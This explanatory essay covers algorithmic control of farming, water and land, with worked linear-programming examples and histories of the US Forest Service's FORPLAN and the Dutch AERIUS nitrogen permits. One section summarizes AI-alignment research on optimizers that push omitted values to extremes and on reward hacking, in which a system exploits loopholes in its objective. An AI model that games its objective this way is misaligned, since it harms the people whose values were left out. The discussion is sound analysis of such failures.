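# Centralized algorithmic control of farming, water and land use, and how it fails

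## What does it mean for an algorithm to run farms, water or land?

Algorithmic control of agriculture means using a computed procedure to make decisions that farmers, officials or water managers would otherwise make case by case, such as what to plant and where, who gets water, how much fertilizer a field receives, and what route a harvest takes. The practice is much older than modern AI. By the time Rickards and McCarthy published *Linear Programming and Practicable Farm Plans* (1966), on farming in the Goondiwindi district of Queensland, economists had been applying linear programming to agriculture for about a decade and had produced a large literature on it. The US Forest Service later used a linear program, FORPLAN, to plan national forests, and the Indian government now sends AI weather forecasts to tens of millions of farmers.

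These procedures work in different ways. An optimizer compares possible plans and returns the one with the best score. A fixed formula turns a few inputs, such as soil type and slope, into a number that determines the decision, without comparing plans. A computed rule ties an action to a threshold. For example, it might cut every farm's water by a fifth when the reservoir falls below half full. Optimizers are the easiest to start with because someone has had to write down their goals.

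### A district with two crops

Take an irrigation district with 100 hectares of land and 400 units of water for the season. Cotton earns $900 a hectare and uses 6 units of water. Wheat earns $400 and uses 2. A planner has to choose two numbers, the hectares of cotton (c) and the hectares of wheat (w), and these are the decision variables. The objective function is the quantity that the planner tells the program to make as large or as small as possible, in this case earnings. The constraints are the limits that any solution must respect. Written out, the problem is:

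- maximize 900c + 400w
- subject to c + w ≤ 100 (land)
- and 6c + 2w ≤ 400 (water), with neither crop below zero.

This is a linear program, an optimizer in which every relationship is a straight line, so the fiftieth hectare of cotton earns as much, and uses as much water, as the first. The standard solution method, the simplex algorithm, moves from one corner of the set of workable plans to a better corner until no move improves the score. *Linear Programming and Marginal Analysis*, a chapter of the textbook *Agricultural Production Economics*, begins with the product that earns most per unit, which in the district is cotton. Cotton alone exhausts the water at about 67 hectares, earns $60,000 and leaves a third of the land idle. Each hectare of wheat needs 2 units of water, enough to grow a third of a hectare of cotton, so planting it gains the district $400 and loses it $300. Switching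 water to wheat raises earnings until the idle land runs out, at 50 hectares of each crop, when earnings reach $65,000 and no further swap increases them.

The solution also yields a shadow price for each constraint, which is how much the objective would improve if the planner loosened that constraint by one unit. Switching a hectare from wheat to cotton takes 4 more units of water and earns $500 more, so an extra unit of water is worth $125. By similar reasoning, an extra hectare of land is worth $150. *Applied Mathematical Programming Using Algebraic Systems*, a textbook by the agricultural economists McCarl and Spreen (2023), shows that a shadow price holds only over a certain range, which the modeller can calculate. In the district, the $125 price holds between 200 and 600 units of water. With less than 200, the farms grow only wheat and an extra unit is worth $200. With more than 600,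 they grow only cotton and extra water is worth nothing.

Suppose the 400 units are the river's whole flow for the season. The best plan then leaves the riverbed dry, even though the arithmetic is correct, because nothing in the model represents the river. If the planner reserves 100 units for the river, the water limit drops to 300 and the best plan becomes 25 hectares of cotton and 75 of wheat.

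| Plan | Cotton (ha) | Wheat (ha) | Water left in river | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat only | 0 | 100 | 200 | $40,000 |
| Cotton only | 66.7 | 0 | 0 | $60,000 |
| Best plan, no reserve | 50 | 50 | 0 | $65,000 |
| Best plan, 100 units reserved | 25 | 75 | 100 | $52,500 |

The 100-unit reserve that protects the river costs $12,500 in lost crop earnings, at the shadow price of $125 per unit. Planners can use this figure from the model, but the model contains no information about what the river is worth.

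The dry river is an externality for fishers and towns downstream, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people or nature outside the decision. If the dry river costs them $20,000 and the reserve would prevent that loss, the first plan brings the region $45,000 in all, less than the $52,500 from the plan with the reserve. The original model would still rank the first plan higher.

Planners could instead put the river into the objective function, with a dollar value for each unit of water left in it. At any value below $125, the farms still take all the water. Just above $125, the best plan switches to wheat alone and the river gets 200 units. No value makes the plan that leaves 100 units the single best one, because the solution to a linear program moves from corner to corner instead of changing gradually. For the same reason, as *Linear Programming and Marginal Analysis* points out, even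 large changes in relative prices may leave a plan unchanged. Cotton could earn anything between $400 and $1,200 a hectare and the half-and-half plan would remain the best one. The choice between treating the river as a limit and giving it a price therefore determines how much water it gets.

Earnings are only a proxy, a measurable substitute for what people want, which in this district might be steady incomes or villages that survive a drought. Other proxies would be worse. For example, a ministry that wants food security might find it hard to measure and tell the planner to maximize hectares under crops instead. The half-cotton plan and the all-wheat plan would then both get the maximum score of 100, even though the all-wheat plan produces more food.

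McCarl and Spreen offer a fair defence of modelling. They think the main benefit of most such exercises is having to state the problem carefully, and that this is often more valuable than any solution. A planner who has to write down a water limit has a chance to ask who else uses the river. But the method does not require the planner to ask, and the program can be solved just as easily either way.

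### Why an omitted goal goes to the extreme

The dry river is an example of a general problem. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) observed that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad for them.

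Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the objective includes only some of them, and resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. If the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is short and fits the district well. Suppose the highest-scoring plan left some water in the river. Moving a little of it onto the fields would raise the score, so that plan could not have been the highest-scoring one.

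A second theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. If the neglected attribute can fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete objective for long enough pushes people's wellbeing below any given level. The harm may not show at first. In the paper's example of a content-recommendation system, whose objective included two of four valued attributes, total value rose before it levelled off and fell. Good results from an early season are therefore weak evidence that an objective is complete.

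How much of this applies to real farms depends on whether the thing the model omits competes for a scarce resource. If the district has 700 units of water, the best plan is 100 hectares of cotton, which uses 600 units and leaves 100 in the river, even though the model doesn't include the river. The same omission from a planning model can therefore be harmless through several wet years and cause damage in the first dry one.

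The forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* raises a different doubt about Russell's claim. The claim is likely to hold when a system drives some quantity to unusual values, but it is less obvious when variables need only reach plausible ones. A canal gate that keeps water at its usual level, for example, does not maximize anything. Judging by its title, the post considers systems that minimize variance dangerous too. In irrigation, this danger could arise if a controller kept its own canal steady by passing every fluctuation back to the river that feeds it.

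An objective can also include everything people care about but represent it crudely. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) relay Neth's criticism that the Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model leaves out such proxies, and then study them. The wider idea that optimizing for a proxy can lead to undesirable outcomes is called Goodhart's law. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and a system may value a certain share of them differently from people. If people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong valuation is enough to make catastrophe possible, because it may rank the worst state highest. Suppose farm software rates a thousand crop plans and gets 999 right, but a bad entry gives the highest score to the plan that ruins the soil with salt. A strong optimizer would pick that plan. The result shows what can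 happen but not how often errors fall in the worst place, so it is a better basis for caution than for a forecast. Cross and colleagues conclude that designers should limit optimization pressure, for instance with quantilizers, which choose from among the top-scoring options instead of always taking the single best.

None of these theorems applies directly to a fixed formula or a threshold rule, since neither searches for anything. But once a score decides who gets land or a permit, farmers and officials have a strong incentive to search for the easiest way to raise it, even at the expense of whatever it leaves out. Quotas, land maps and permit formulas therefore belong in the same inquiry as optimizers, because they too replace judgement with an incomplete written quantity.

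### From advice to closed loop

The district could apply its half-and-half plan in four ways. In an advisory system, a person must accept a recommendation before anything happens, so the plan would be a suggested crop mix that each grower could ignore. As a default rule, the plan would take effect unless a grower applied for an exception. As a binding allocation, it would set a volume of water for each farm, with a fine for anyone who exceeded it. Under closed-loop control, the system would measure, decide and act without waiting for a person. For example, sensors would monitor the canal and software would use their readings to move the gates.

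McCarl and Spreen doubt that the stronger forms are common. They think such models are probably used least often to prescribe an exact decision, because very few circumstances allow that much trust, and that most models guide a decision or predict its consequences. Their judgment is based on experience, not a count. It also describes what modellers intend, but an agency can make a model's guidance legally binding by adopting it as the official plan.

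In the summer of 2025, the Indian Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare sent AI-based monsoon forecasts by text message to 38 million farmers, according to Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions*. The forecasts were advice, and the farmers still decided for themselves when to plant, whether to buy more seed, and whether to switch crops or wait.

*IOGRUCloud* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026), a paper from the company that makes the system, describes a commercial greenhouse system with four levels of autonomy. At the first level, the software only raises alerts. At the second, it recommends changes, each with a confidence score, and the operator accepts or dismisses them. At the third, it acts alone within bounds that the operator sets, such as 2 °C either side of the planned temperature or 20% more or less irrigation. It is not allowed to change day length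 or the timing of growth stages at this level, because their effects on the plants are irreversible. The fourth level, full autonomy, becomes available only after three complete growth cycles with documented results.

The greenhouse controller also illustrates the use of a proxy. Its main target is vapour pressure deficit, roughly how strongly the air draws water out of leaves, and the software looks for the combination of temperature and humidity that meets this target with the least energy. The published objective penalizes departures from the target, energy cost, equipment wear and breaches of the climate limits, but it does not include the harvest. Plant physiologists have good grounds for linking vapour pressure deficit to growth, so the proxy may well be sound, but a grower who uses it is relying on that link.

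The degree of algorithmic control has to be judged decision by decision, because it can vary within a single farm or even a single machine. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) rates farm machinery on two separate scales, one for driving and one for the work itself, since a tractor may steer itself while its driver still runs the sprayer. The degree of control is also separate from how capable the software is. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) sort AI agents (software that takes actions on a user's behalf) by the role left to the user, which ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, so a very capable agent may have to ask before each step. In agriculture, there is also ample room for a crude formula to have binding power over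 thousands of farms.

### Automated is not the same as centralized

Centralized control means that one body or system makes or fixes decisions for many farms, fields or water users. An official who sets every village's sowing plan at a desk has centralized control without a computer. A thermostat used by a single grower is automatic but not centralized. India's monsoon forecasts are an intermediate case, because farmers still made their own decisions but the information came from one source. According to the University of Chicago's *Artificial Intelligence is Helping Indian Farmers Adapt to Climate Change*, researchers tested competing models and combined the two best with historical rainfall records to produce a single forecast.

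Total Channel Control, a patented system for irrigation canals, is harder to classify as centralized. According to the University of Melbourne's *Automated irrigation improves water productivity*, radio-linked sensors measure flows and water levels, and software continually adjusts the gates to match demand. The lag between a farmer's order and the delivery of water fell from weeks to hours. No person intervenes between the measurement and the gate adjustment, so the loop is closed. Yet *Total Channel Control™*, by Mareels, Ooi and colleagues, describes the control as decentralized and distributed, and reports that it comes close to the best achievable performance for the whole network. This suggests that good coordination does not require one central computer that decides everything.

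Wherever the computing happens, one operator usually sets the terms on which farmers may order water from a shared canal. The greenhouse system has a similar split between local and shared control. Each site's controllers run locally and keep working if the network fails, but a cloud service shared across more than 30 facilities passes settings learned at established sites on to new ones. This spreads good settings quickly, but it could spread bad ones too.

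### Five ways to fail

When one of these systems does harm, the remedy depends on what went wrong.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Farm example |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted objective | Something people value appears in neither the objective nor the constraints | The crop plan that earns most leaves no water in the river |
| Bad proxy | The measured stand-in comes apart from the aim behind it | A food-security target in hectares gives full credit for cotton |
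| Model error | The goal is sound, but the model misdescribes the world | Cotton turns out to need 7 units of water a hectare, not 6, and the canal runs short before harvest |
| Gaming | People change their behaviour or data to satisfy a rule without serving its purpose | A grower registers cotton as wheat to escape a limit on thirsty crops |
| Common-mode failure | Many farms fail at once because they depend on the same component | One faulty weather feed makes every controller in a valley skip irrigation on the same hot night |

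Omitted objectives and bad proxies are easy to confuse, but they need different fixes. A planner can fix an omission by adding the missing objective, such as a reserve for the river, but has to replace or repair a bad proxy. Adding a river reserve to the hectare target would still leave cotton counted as food. Asaf Tzachor and colleagues describe the danger of omission in a 2022 risk analysis, *Responsible artificial intelligence in agriculture requires systemic understanding of risks and externalities*, where they warn of unintended social and ecological consequences from models that optimize for yield. The AI researchers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use "negative side effects" for harm to features that designers left out, and "reward hacking" for an optimizer's exploitation of loopholes in its objective. In farm policy, "gaming" means that people find the loopholes.

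Optimization makes errors in the model more harmful. The district's best plan uses every hectare and every unit of water, so it leaves no reserve if an estimate is wrong. If cotton really needs 7 units of water per hectare, the half-and-half plan requires 450 units, but the district has only 400. A planner who had known the true figure would have chosen 40 hectares of cotton and 60 of wheat and earned $60,000. McCarl and Spreen list certainty among the assumptions of linear programming, meaning that the modeller treats every price, yield and water requirement as a known constant. They add that in practice these are usually statistical estimates, and recommend varying them to see how much the plan changes.

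Common-mode failure is the type of failure most closely tied to centralization. When a hundred farmers misjudge the weather in different ways, some plant too early and others too late, and the district still has a crop. But if they all rely on one forecast, they can all make the same mistake. Leaving the final decision to farmers reduces this risk only to the extent that they disagree with the advice. Outlook Business reports that a newer Indian system issues local forecasts every Wednesday of when the monsoon will arrive, up to four weeks ahead and with an error of around four days. It gives probabilities rather than a single date, so farmers have some reason to hedge in different ways.

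The failures also differ in who can see them. If a water requirement is wrong, the canal runs short and the operator's own readings record it. Those readings don't reveal an omitted objective. In the year the river dried out, the planner's figures would show $65,000 and full use of the water. Finding the omission takes oversight, which means any person or body outside the system who can detect a harm or get it corrected. A fisher downstream can detect the harm without having any power to get it corrected.

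## What happened when the US Forest Service planned forests with a linear program?

In December 1979 the US Forest Service told the planners of every national forest to use the same linear program, FORPLAN. The agency managed some 191 million acres in 43 states, and the program scheduled their use for a century or more ahead. The case is unusually well documented because the agency published a critique of its own planning in 1990, with volumes by staff and outside researchers, and Congress's technology advisers published a report in 1992.

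### Why every forest got the same model

The National Forest Management Act of 1976 grew out of a dispute over clearcutting. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Forest Service Planning* (1992), Congress passed it largely in response to lawsuits that would have substantially reduced federal timber sales. The Act required a team from several disciplines to write one plan for all of a forest's resources, with the public involved. Two provisions were well suited to computation. One barred most logging on land unsuited to timber production, and the other, known as non-declining even flow, generally limited each forest's timber sales to an amount the forest could sustain forever.

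The Act left the choice of method to the agency, which already had several models. The Resource Capability System worked watershed by watershed and included every resource in its objective function, but it scheduled timber poorly and never gained wide acceptance. FORPLAN descended from two harvest schedulers, Timber RAM (1971) and its successor, and borrowed some features of the watershed model. Associate Chief Douglas Leisz made FORPLAN the primary tool because the agency feared that competing models would cause confusion and excessive cost.

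The order covered even forests with hardly any timber to schedule. In *Effectiveness of Decisionmaking*, a volume of the agency's critique, Bosworth, Twiss and colleagues (1990) estimated that timber was significant on only a quarter to a third of the system, and concluded that elsewhere the model mainly added complexity and delay. The order called for the same model, but forests shared little more than a common format, because the agency issued more than 20 releases and each forest built its own inputs.

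### How FORPLAN chose a plan

Planners first divided a forest into analysis areas, each made up of land with similar soils, trees and costs. The pieces of an area did not have to adjoin. For each area the planners then wrote a menu of schedules, such as clearcutting in the second decade and replanting, thinning in the third, or leaving the trees alone. Every schedule needed figures for its costs and for its yields of timber, water, wildlife and recreation over 100 years or more. From these menus FORPLAN chose how many acres of each area to manage in each way. In simplified form:

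- choose x(a,s), the acres of area a managed under schedule s
- to maximize the sum of v(a,s) × x(a,s), where v is present net value per acre
- subject to the acres chosen in each area adding up to the size of that area
- and H(1) ≤ H(2) ≤ H(3) and so on, where H(t) is the timber cut in decade t.

Present net value is the value of everything produced minus the costs, with future amounts discounted. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a dollar of timber sold in 50 years counts as 14 cents today, so the objective favours early cutting. The last line of the problem is the even-flow rule, which limits the harvest in the first decade to what can be matched in later decades. Planners added many other constraints, for instance to protect habitat or to require a road before any logging.

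The flow rule can raise today's harvest as well as limit it, because it ties that harvest to trees that nobody has planted yet. Suppose a forest holds 1,000 units of old timber and its planners expect regrowth to supply 150 units a decade from the sixth decade on. Over ten decades, the highest steady harvest is 175 units a decade. If the planners raise the regrowth estimate to 190, the permitted harvest immediately rises to 195. An optimistic estimate of regrowth in the 2040s could therefore justify cutting more old trees in the 1980s, decades before anyone could check it.

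### Feasible in total, infeasible on the ground

FORPLAN worked with acres, but it did not record which acres were next to each other unless someone added that information. For example, suppose a forest has four ripe stands of 40 acres each. The model treats them as one 160-acre analysis area and schedules all of it for cutting this decade. But forest rules commonly limit the size of a single clearing, and they might bar crews from cutting two stands in the same decade if the stands share an edge.

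| Where the ripe stands lie | Harvest in the model | Harvest the rule allows |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered across the forest | 160 acres | 160 acres |
| Together in a two-by-two block | 160 acres | 80 acres |

In the block, crews can cut only two stands that touch at a corner, which is half the planned harvest, yet the two forests are identical in the model. Capping the total harvest at 80 acres would make the plan workable for the block, but it would also needlessly halve the harvest from the scattered stands. To plan correctly for both forests, the planner has to specify which stands are neighbours, which makes the model much bigger.

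The first version of FORPLAN didn't let analysts specify whether land was contiguous. The second did, but the Office of Technology Assessment reported that it could handle only a few layouts. The office concluded that the model overestimated what a forest could produce because it lacked spatial detail. The same gap affected wildlife and water, for which the layout of a harvest probably matters more than its acreage. One large tract of old forest counts the same in an acreage total as scattered fragments with the same combined area.

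One forest supervisor complained to Teeguarden that the linear program's solutions had no relation to what was on the ground (*National Forest Planning Under RPA/NFMA*, 1990). Teeguarden, a Berkeley forestry professor, had served on the committee of scientists that helped develop the planning regulations, so he was not a hostile reviewer. A manager given an impossible harvest figure had three bad choices: pursue it and risk breaking environmental standards, depart from the plan, or start revising the plan.

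### Weak data and hidden assumptions

The linear program, FORPLAN, needed more information than anyone had. Hoekstra, Alward and colleagues (1990), in *Analytical Tools and Information*, asked forest and regional staff how they had analysed 18 kinds of output, from timber to cultural resources. Of 347 cases, 143 went into FORPLAN. Staff had checked the yield tables against real forest data in only 14 of those. Another 76 relied on untested tables, and the rest entered as constraints. Nobody analysed the output in 62 of the 347 cases, including 13 where at least one forest had identified it as an issue.

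*National Forest Planning* (Shands, Sample and LeMaster 1990), an outside study for the agency's critique, reported that Forest Service leaders had told forest staff not to collect new data for the first plans. The plans were supposed to be finished quickly and improved in later revisions. Instead they took about a decade, and the existing inventories became more outdated in the meantime.

The main burden was the time and staff the models required. Economic analysts reported spending most of their time building models and far less using them, so they seldom tested how changing the assumptions affected the results. Staff turnover made this worse. When Teeguarden visited Oregon's Siuslaw National Forest, only two of the ten original team members were still assigned there.

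Outsiders had little chance of checking the work. The final user's guide came out in 1986, about six years after planners began using the system. In the survey by Hoekstra and colleagues, 31 of 47 respondents reported problems with documentation or computer records, and some forests had lost the files for their models. The Sequoia plan of 1988 ran to 1,500 pages, yet Teeguarden found such plans "basically opaque". When he tried to trace how six forests had decided which land was suitable for timber, he found that three had replaced the prescribed procedure with an ad hoc, subjective one without documenting it, so readers could easily have attributed those decisions to the computer.

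### What had a price and what did not

Timber was the only resource with a true market price. Recreation and other uses entered the objective function at values economists had estimated using methods in which analysts had little faith. Scenery, soil productivity, endangered species and undisturbed ecosystems entered only as constraints, like the river reserve in the cotton district. The solution had to meet each minimum, but exceeding one added nothing to the objective. The Office of Technology Assessment objected that this made sustaining ecosystems a limit on production when it should have been a goal of management.

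That criticism is fair, but better prices might not have changed the plans much. Economists and analysts told Hoekstra and colleagues that different values for unpriced benefits would have changed each plan's present net value but had little effect on how the land was allocated. The constraints largely determined the allocation. Planners could have used shadow prices to see what each constraint cost, but the survey team thought it unlikely that planners on most forests had done so. The people who wrote the constraints had more influence over a plan than those who set the prices, and the constraints were the hardest part for outsiders to see.

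The dispute over clearcutting led to the 1976 Act, which allowed the practice only where it was the optimal method. Yet most plans never properly compared it with the alternatives, partly because comparable yield figures for selective logging did not exist. FORPLAN was also easier to use for even-aged forestry, in which crews clear a stand and the new trees grow up together, and the agency had not carried the legal test over into its planning regulations.

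### Why analysts wanted to keep it

Despite these problems, 37 of the 47 people who answered the survey on FORPLAN wanted to keep using it. Most were analysts and planners who had put years of work into the system, so their support is weak evidence that it produced good plans. But they also knew its faults best, and they made many of the criticisms above.

Their reasons were practical. A forest team had to compare thousands of combinations of land and treatment over a century while keeping the timber flow from falling, which no one can do by hand. Teeguarden listed 19 kinds of forest-level analysis that the regulations required and judged that FORPLAN could contribute to all but three. He called it the best available system. He also found that the newer plans were much better at showing what constraints cost, which suggests that forest teams were learning to use the model for what it did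 best, showing what the public would give up under each alternative.

The model also forced the agency's specialists to talk to one another, because hydrologists, biologists, archaeologists and foresters all had to express their concerns in one format. Some observers thought this kept foresters from imposing their own goals on the land. In the survey, 21 of the 47 respondents thought such tools had helped the move to integrated planning, and ten thought they had hampered it.

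Managers in the field were less enthusiastic. O'Neal, Pozzuto and colleagues (1990), in *Usefulness of Forest Plans*, collected 178 responses from agency managers, most of them district rangers. The managers lacked confidence in many of the model outputs, but they valued the plans' written standards and guidelines, which made practice more consistent from one forest to the next. After the system had been in use for nine years, Kent, Bare and colleagues (1991) judged in *Natural Resource Land Management Planning Using Large-Scale Linear Programs* that it worked technically, but that the Forest Service had never made clear what role it should play in planning.

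### Did the model drive the cutting?

Critics often blamed FORPLAN for plans that favoured timber, and some evidence supports them. Participants in the workshops that Shands and colleagues held around the country described decisions as "blindly driven" by the model. In the analysts' survey, 34 of 47 said the analysis had a moderate to strong influence on the plan, and one complaint was that "people took FORPLAN and its results as gospel".

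Bosworth and colleagues interviewed 62 Forest Service employees and 19 members of the public. Interviewees repeatedly said that regional foresters had set the allowable timber sale for each forest, on strong direction from Washington. Officials in Washington denied taking the decision away from the regions. Forest staff, however, said that public comment had greatly affected many other parts of the plans but had barely changed the timber figure. Many felt strongly that only the alternatives close to the status quo were serious, and that the others were included just to satisfy the process.

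If that is right, the constraints often left the optimizer few plans to choose from. When an analyst requires timber output to at least match the historical level, the model will produce a plan that does so, and the printout will label it the plan with the highest present net value. That label is accurate only among plans that meet the timber requirement. Shands and colleagues reported that many officials who joined late in the process had little idea how tightly their own forest's model was constrained.

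The Forest Service was under pressure to sell timber regardless of its models. Congress assigned a volume to sell each year, and the agency judged its managers on whether they met their share. Counties also benefited from timber sales because the Forest Service returned a quarter of its gross receipts, mostly from timber, to the states for roads and schools. In some Pacific Northwest counties, these payments covered up to 80 percent of operating budgets. Once the plans were finished, budgets determined which parts managers could carry out. The Sequoia plan called for nearly $20 million a year, but the forest had about $12 million. Congress also funded each resource separately, so a manager could receive money for one part of a plan and not another.

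The Forest Service had meant to finish 123 plans by 1985, but by July 1989 it had finished 91. The Siuslaw, in the timber country of coastal Oregon, still had no final plan, so its heavy logging in the 1980s cannot have followed one and needs another explanation.

FORPLAN was therefore probably not the main cause of heavy logging, but it was not neutral. The model itself overestimated feasible harvests because it ignored layout and relied on untested yields, although Shands and colleagues noted that outdated growth estimates sometimes made the sustainable harvest look too small. It also made a political target look like the result of a calculation. K. Norman Johnson, its principal author, described the model as "a formidable roadblock" to outsiders who wanted to push the forests in another direction. How much timber the forests would have cut without FORPLAN is unknown, because interviews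 and surveys cannot establish that.

### Appeals, injunctions and the owl

The first check on the plans was the agency's own appeals process, which was open to anyone. California's attorney general and the Sierra Club appealed the Sequoia plan. Appeals were slow and often ran past their deadlines, but they forced the Forest Service to clarify which decisions a plan included.

In 1988 a federal court in Wyoming ruled that a forest plan's production targets were goals, and that environmental standards took precedence where the two conflicted. In optimization terms, the Forest Service had to satisfy the constraints but did not have to reach the planned harvest. In 1989, in a rare case of a judge rejecting the inputs to a planning model, a federal court in Colorado found that the data behind one forest's allowable timber sale were "inaccurate and outdated" and ordered the agency to redo the affected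 parts of the plan.

The largest correction concerned the northern spotted owl, which nests in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest. The planning regulations required each forest to maintain viable populations of its native vertebrates. Determining what a viable population needs was one of the three tasks that Teeguarden judged FORPLAN unable to do. A planner could add a constraint that reserved owl habitat, but biologists had to determine how many acres the owls needed and how close together those acres had to be.

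In March 1989 Judge William Dwyer, of the federal court in Seattle, temporarily blocked timber sales in owl habitat. That autumn Congress responded with a temporary law that shielded many sales from the lawsuits and set how much timber the region's forests had to offer for sale. In May 1991, in *Seattle Audubon Society v. Evans*, Dwyer barred further sales in owl habitat until the Forest Service adopted a lawful plan to protect the bird. He attributed the violations to higher authorities in the executive branch and said that the scientists, foresters and rangers below them were not responsible. This fits what agency staff had told the 1990 reviewers about the timber targets.

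The injunction worked as oversight because the court did not need to understand the linear program. The owl's supporters could count birds and map old forest, the regulations set a standard independent of the model, and the judge had the power to stop the sales. But the injunction came more than eleven years after the agency adopted FORPLAN, and it could not replace trees that took centuries to grow. Linear programs generally treat such losses as reversible.

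The Northwest Forest Plan of 1994 ended the deadlock on about 24 million acres of federal land in Washington, Oregon and northern California. Planners first mapped large reserves of old forest and protected strips along streams, then planned most of the timber harvest on the remaining land. Expected timber sales fell to roughly a quarter of their 1980s level. Dwyer upheld the plan that December.

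### Planning after FORPLAN

The Forest Service kept using linear programming. In the 1990s it replaced FORPLAN with Spectrum, a newer program of the same kind. The Office of Technology Assessment had largely expected this, having judged that some such model was probably necessary to check long-term timber flow. Other systems were also available by then. *Decision Support Systems for Ecosystem Management* (Mowrer 1997) compared 24 computer systems that could support decisions about forests. Digital maps also became routine, so planners had much less excuse for ignoring where stands lie.

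The agency's 2012 planning rule, which governed plan revisions in 2025, does not require any particular model. The agency assesses a forest's conditions, revises its plan, and then monitors the results, and it must use the best available scientific information throughout. The rule makes ecosystem health a separate requirement and keeps the old rule limiting timber sales to what a forest can sustain.

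National volume targets have also returned. A July 2025 budget law requires the Forest Service to increase its timber sales by at least 250 million board feet each year from fiscal 2026 through 2034. (A board foot is the volume of a plank one foot square and one inch thick.) If the agency complies, it will sell at least 2.25 billion board feet more in 2034 than in 2025.

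## Can a pollution model decide which farms may expand?

A Dutch farmer who wants to build a bigger barn has to use AERIUS, a government computer model, to show how much of the barn's nitrogen will land on protected nature. AERIUS predicts the pollution rather than searching for a best plan as FORPLAN did, and the permit rules turn that prediction into a yes or a no. Between 2015 and 2019 the government also issued permits based on pollution cuts it expected to make later, until the country's highest administrative court struck the arrangement down. About 2,500 businesses that had followed the rules lost their legal protection. Scientists, officials and lawyers still disagree about how small an amount of nitrogen the model can attribute to a single farm.

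### How farm ammonia damages nature

Manure gives off ammonia, a gas that contains nitrogen. Traffic, industry and other burning of fuel give off nitrogen oxides. Leen Hordijk, who led the main scientific review of AERIUS, wrote in *Twee alternatieven voor het Nederlandse stikstofbeleid* (2024) that most Dutch nitrogen oxides land outside the country, while the ammonia lands inside it.

Extra nitrogen harms heaths, bogs and fens, where many species depend on poor soil. It acidifies the ground and feeds fast-growing plants, helping them crowd out the rest. Peat moss can absorb some of the nitrogen, but only until the moss is saturated. In ponds, excess nutrients can deplete the oxygen that the great crested newt needs.

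Ecologists express a habitat's tolerance as a critical deposition value, the amount of nitrogen per hectare per year above which its quality is at risk. The unit is the mole (mol), which for nitrogen is 14 grams. *De illusie van een betrouwbare stikstof-modelwerkelijkheid* (Meester, 2025), a critique that the agriculture ministry commissioned from a professor of probability, collects values from official nature analyses. The value is 714 mol for dry heath and 500 for pools with little capacity to neutralize acid. A single site near the German border contains habitats with values from 500 to 1,857. These figures look more exact than they are, since 714 mol is a round 10 kilograms converted to moles. The ecologist Roland Bobbink, whose work the analyses cite, told Meester that the values are really ranges.

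A critical deposition value is an indicator of risk, and the chance of damage grows the further and longer deposition exceeds it. According to Hordijk, Dutch policy instead treated even the slightest excess as damaging.

### From a barn to a hexagon

The National Institute for Public Health and the Environment (RIVM) built AERIUS and opened it to the public in 2015. National regulations prescribe it, so every applicant's case depends on the same software. The calculation has four steps:

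1. The applicant describes the source. A livestock farmer enters the type of barn and the number of animals, and a builder enters the age and engine class of each excavator. The software converts this into emissions.
2. A dispersion model estimates where the wind will carry the nitrogen and how much will land on each cell of a map. The cells are hexagons of one hectare, and they cover the whole country.
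3. The software compares the result with the critical deposition values of sensitive habitats within 25 kilometres.
4. Ecologists and permit officials use the comparison to judge whether the project may go ahead.

Suppose a new barn would add 0.3 mol a year to a hectare of fen that already receives 1,400 mol and can tolerate 500. The barn would add only about 0.02% to what already falls there, but this still counts against the farmer. Chris Backes of Utrecht University and Arthur Petersen of University College London explain in *Reflectie over de (juridische) noodzaak van flankerend beleid* (2026) that Dutch courts assume any addition to an overloaded site may do harm unless research shows otherwise.

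AERIUS comes in two forms. AERIUS Monitor estimates the total nitrogen landing on each site from all sources. AERIUS Calculator, the version used for permits, estimates what one project contributes. Both produce the same result each time for the same inputs, and neither result includes a margin of error.

### Permits against future cuts

European law allows a project that may significantly affect a protected site only if the authority is certain that the site will not suffer. There are narrow exceptions for projects of overriding public interest. Since many Dutch sites already received too much nitrogen, few farms near them could expand. The government's answer in 2015 was the Programma Aanpak Stikstof (PAS), or Programmatic Approach to Nitrogen. Stibbe's *The impact of the Division's PAN decision*, an analysis by a law firm, sets out how it worked:

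1. The government listed measures to restore habitats and cut emissions at source, added the reductions it expected to happen anyway, and forecast how far deposition would fall.
2. It set aside part of that future fall as "room for development", an amount of new pollution that the economy could use.
3. It carried out one general assessment, which concluded in advance that using this room would not harm the sites.
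4. Authorities handed out the room through permits. An applicant could rely on the general assessment instead of commissioning one, and projects of special importance had first call.

The smallest sources did not need a permit at all.

| Calculated addition to a hectare of protected nature | What the farmer had to do |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 mol a year | Nothing |
| Between 0.05 and 1 mol | Notify the authorities |
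| Above 1 mol | Apply for a permit |

The rules also allowed the 1 mol limit to drop to 0.05 mol, in which case anything larger needed a permit.

Suppose a hectare receives 1,500 mol of deposition a year, and officials expect their measures to remove 100. They reserve half of that reduction for nature and allot the other half to farms that want to grow. If the measures work as expected, deposition falls to 1,450 mol. If they remove only 30, it rises to 1,520, because the farms have already built their barns. Optimistic estimates of regrowth posed a similar risk in FORPLAN.

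### Why the court struck it down

The Council of State, the highest administrative court, first asked the European Court of Justice for guidance. In November 2018 the European court answered that a programme of this kind was acceptable in principle. But the programme's assessment had to leave no reasonable scientific doubt that the sites would be unharmed, and the authority could not count benefits that were still uncertain at the time of the assessment.

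On 29 May 2019 the Council of State ruled that the PAS failed this test. Some restoration work had not started or was too vaguely described. Some measures to cut emissions were not yet in force, and nobody could establish their effect on each hexagon with enough certainty. The government had therefore allocated room for development before the reductions meant to offset it existed.

The court also objected that the PAS put two kinds of measure into one total. A country must take some measures just to stop its protected sites from deteriorating, and only measures beyond those can compensate for a new barn.

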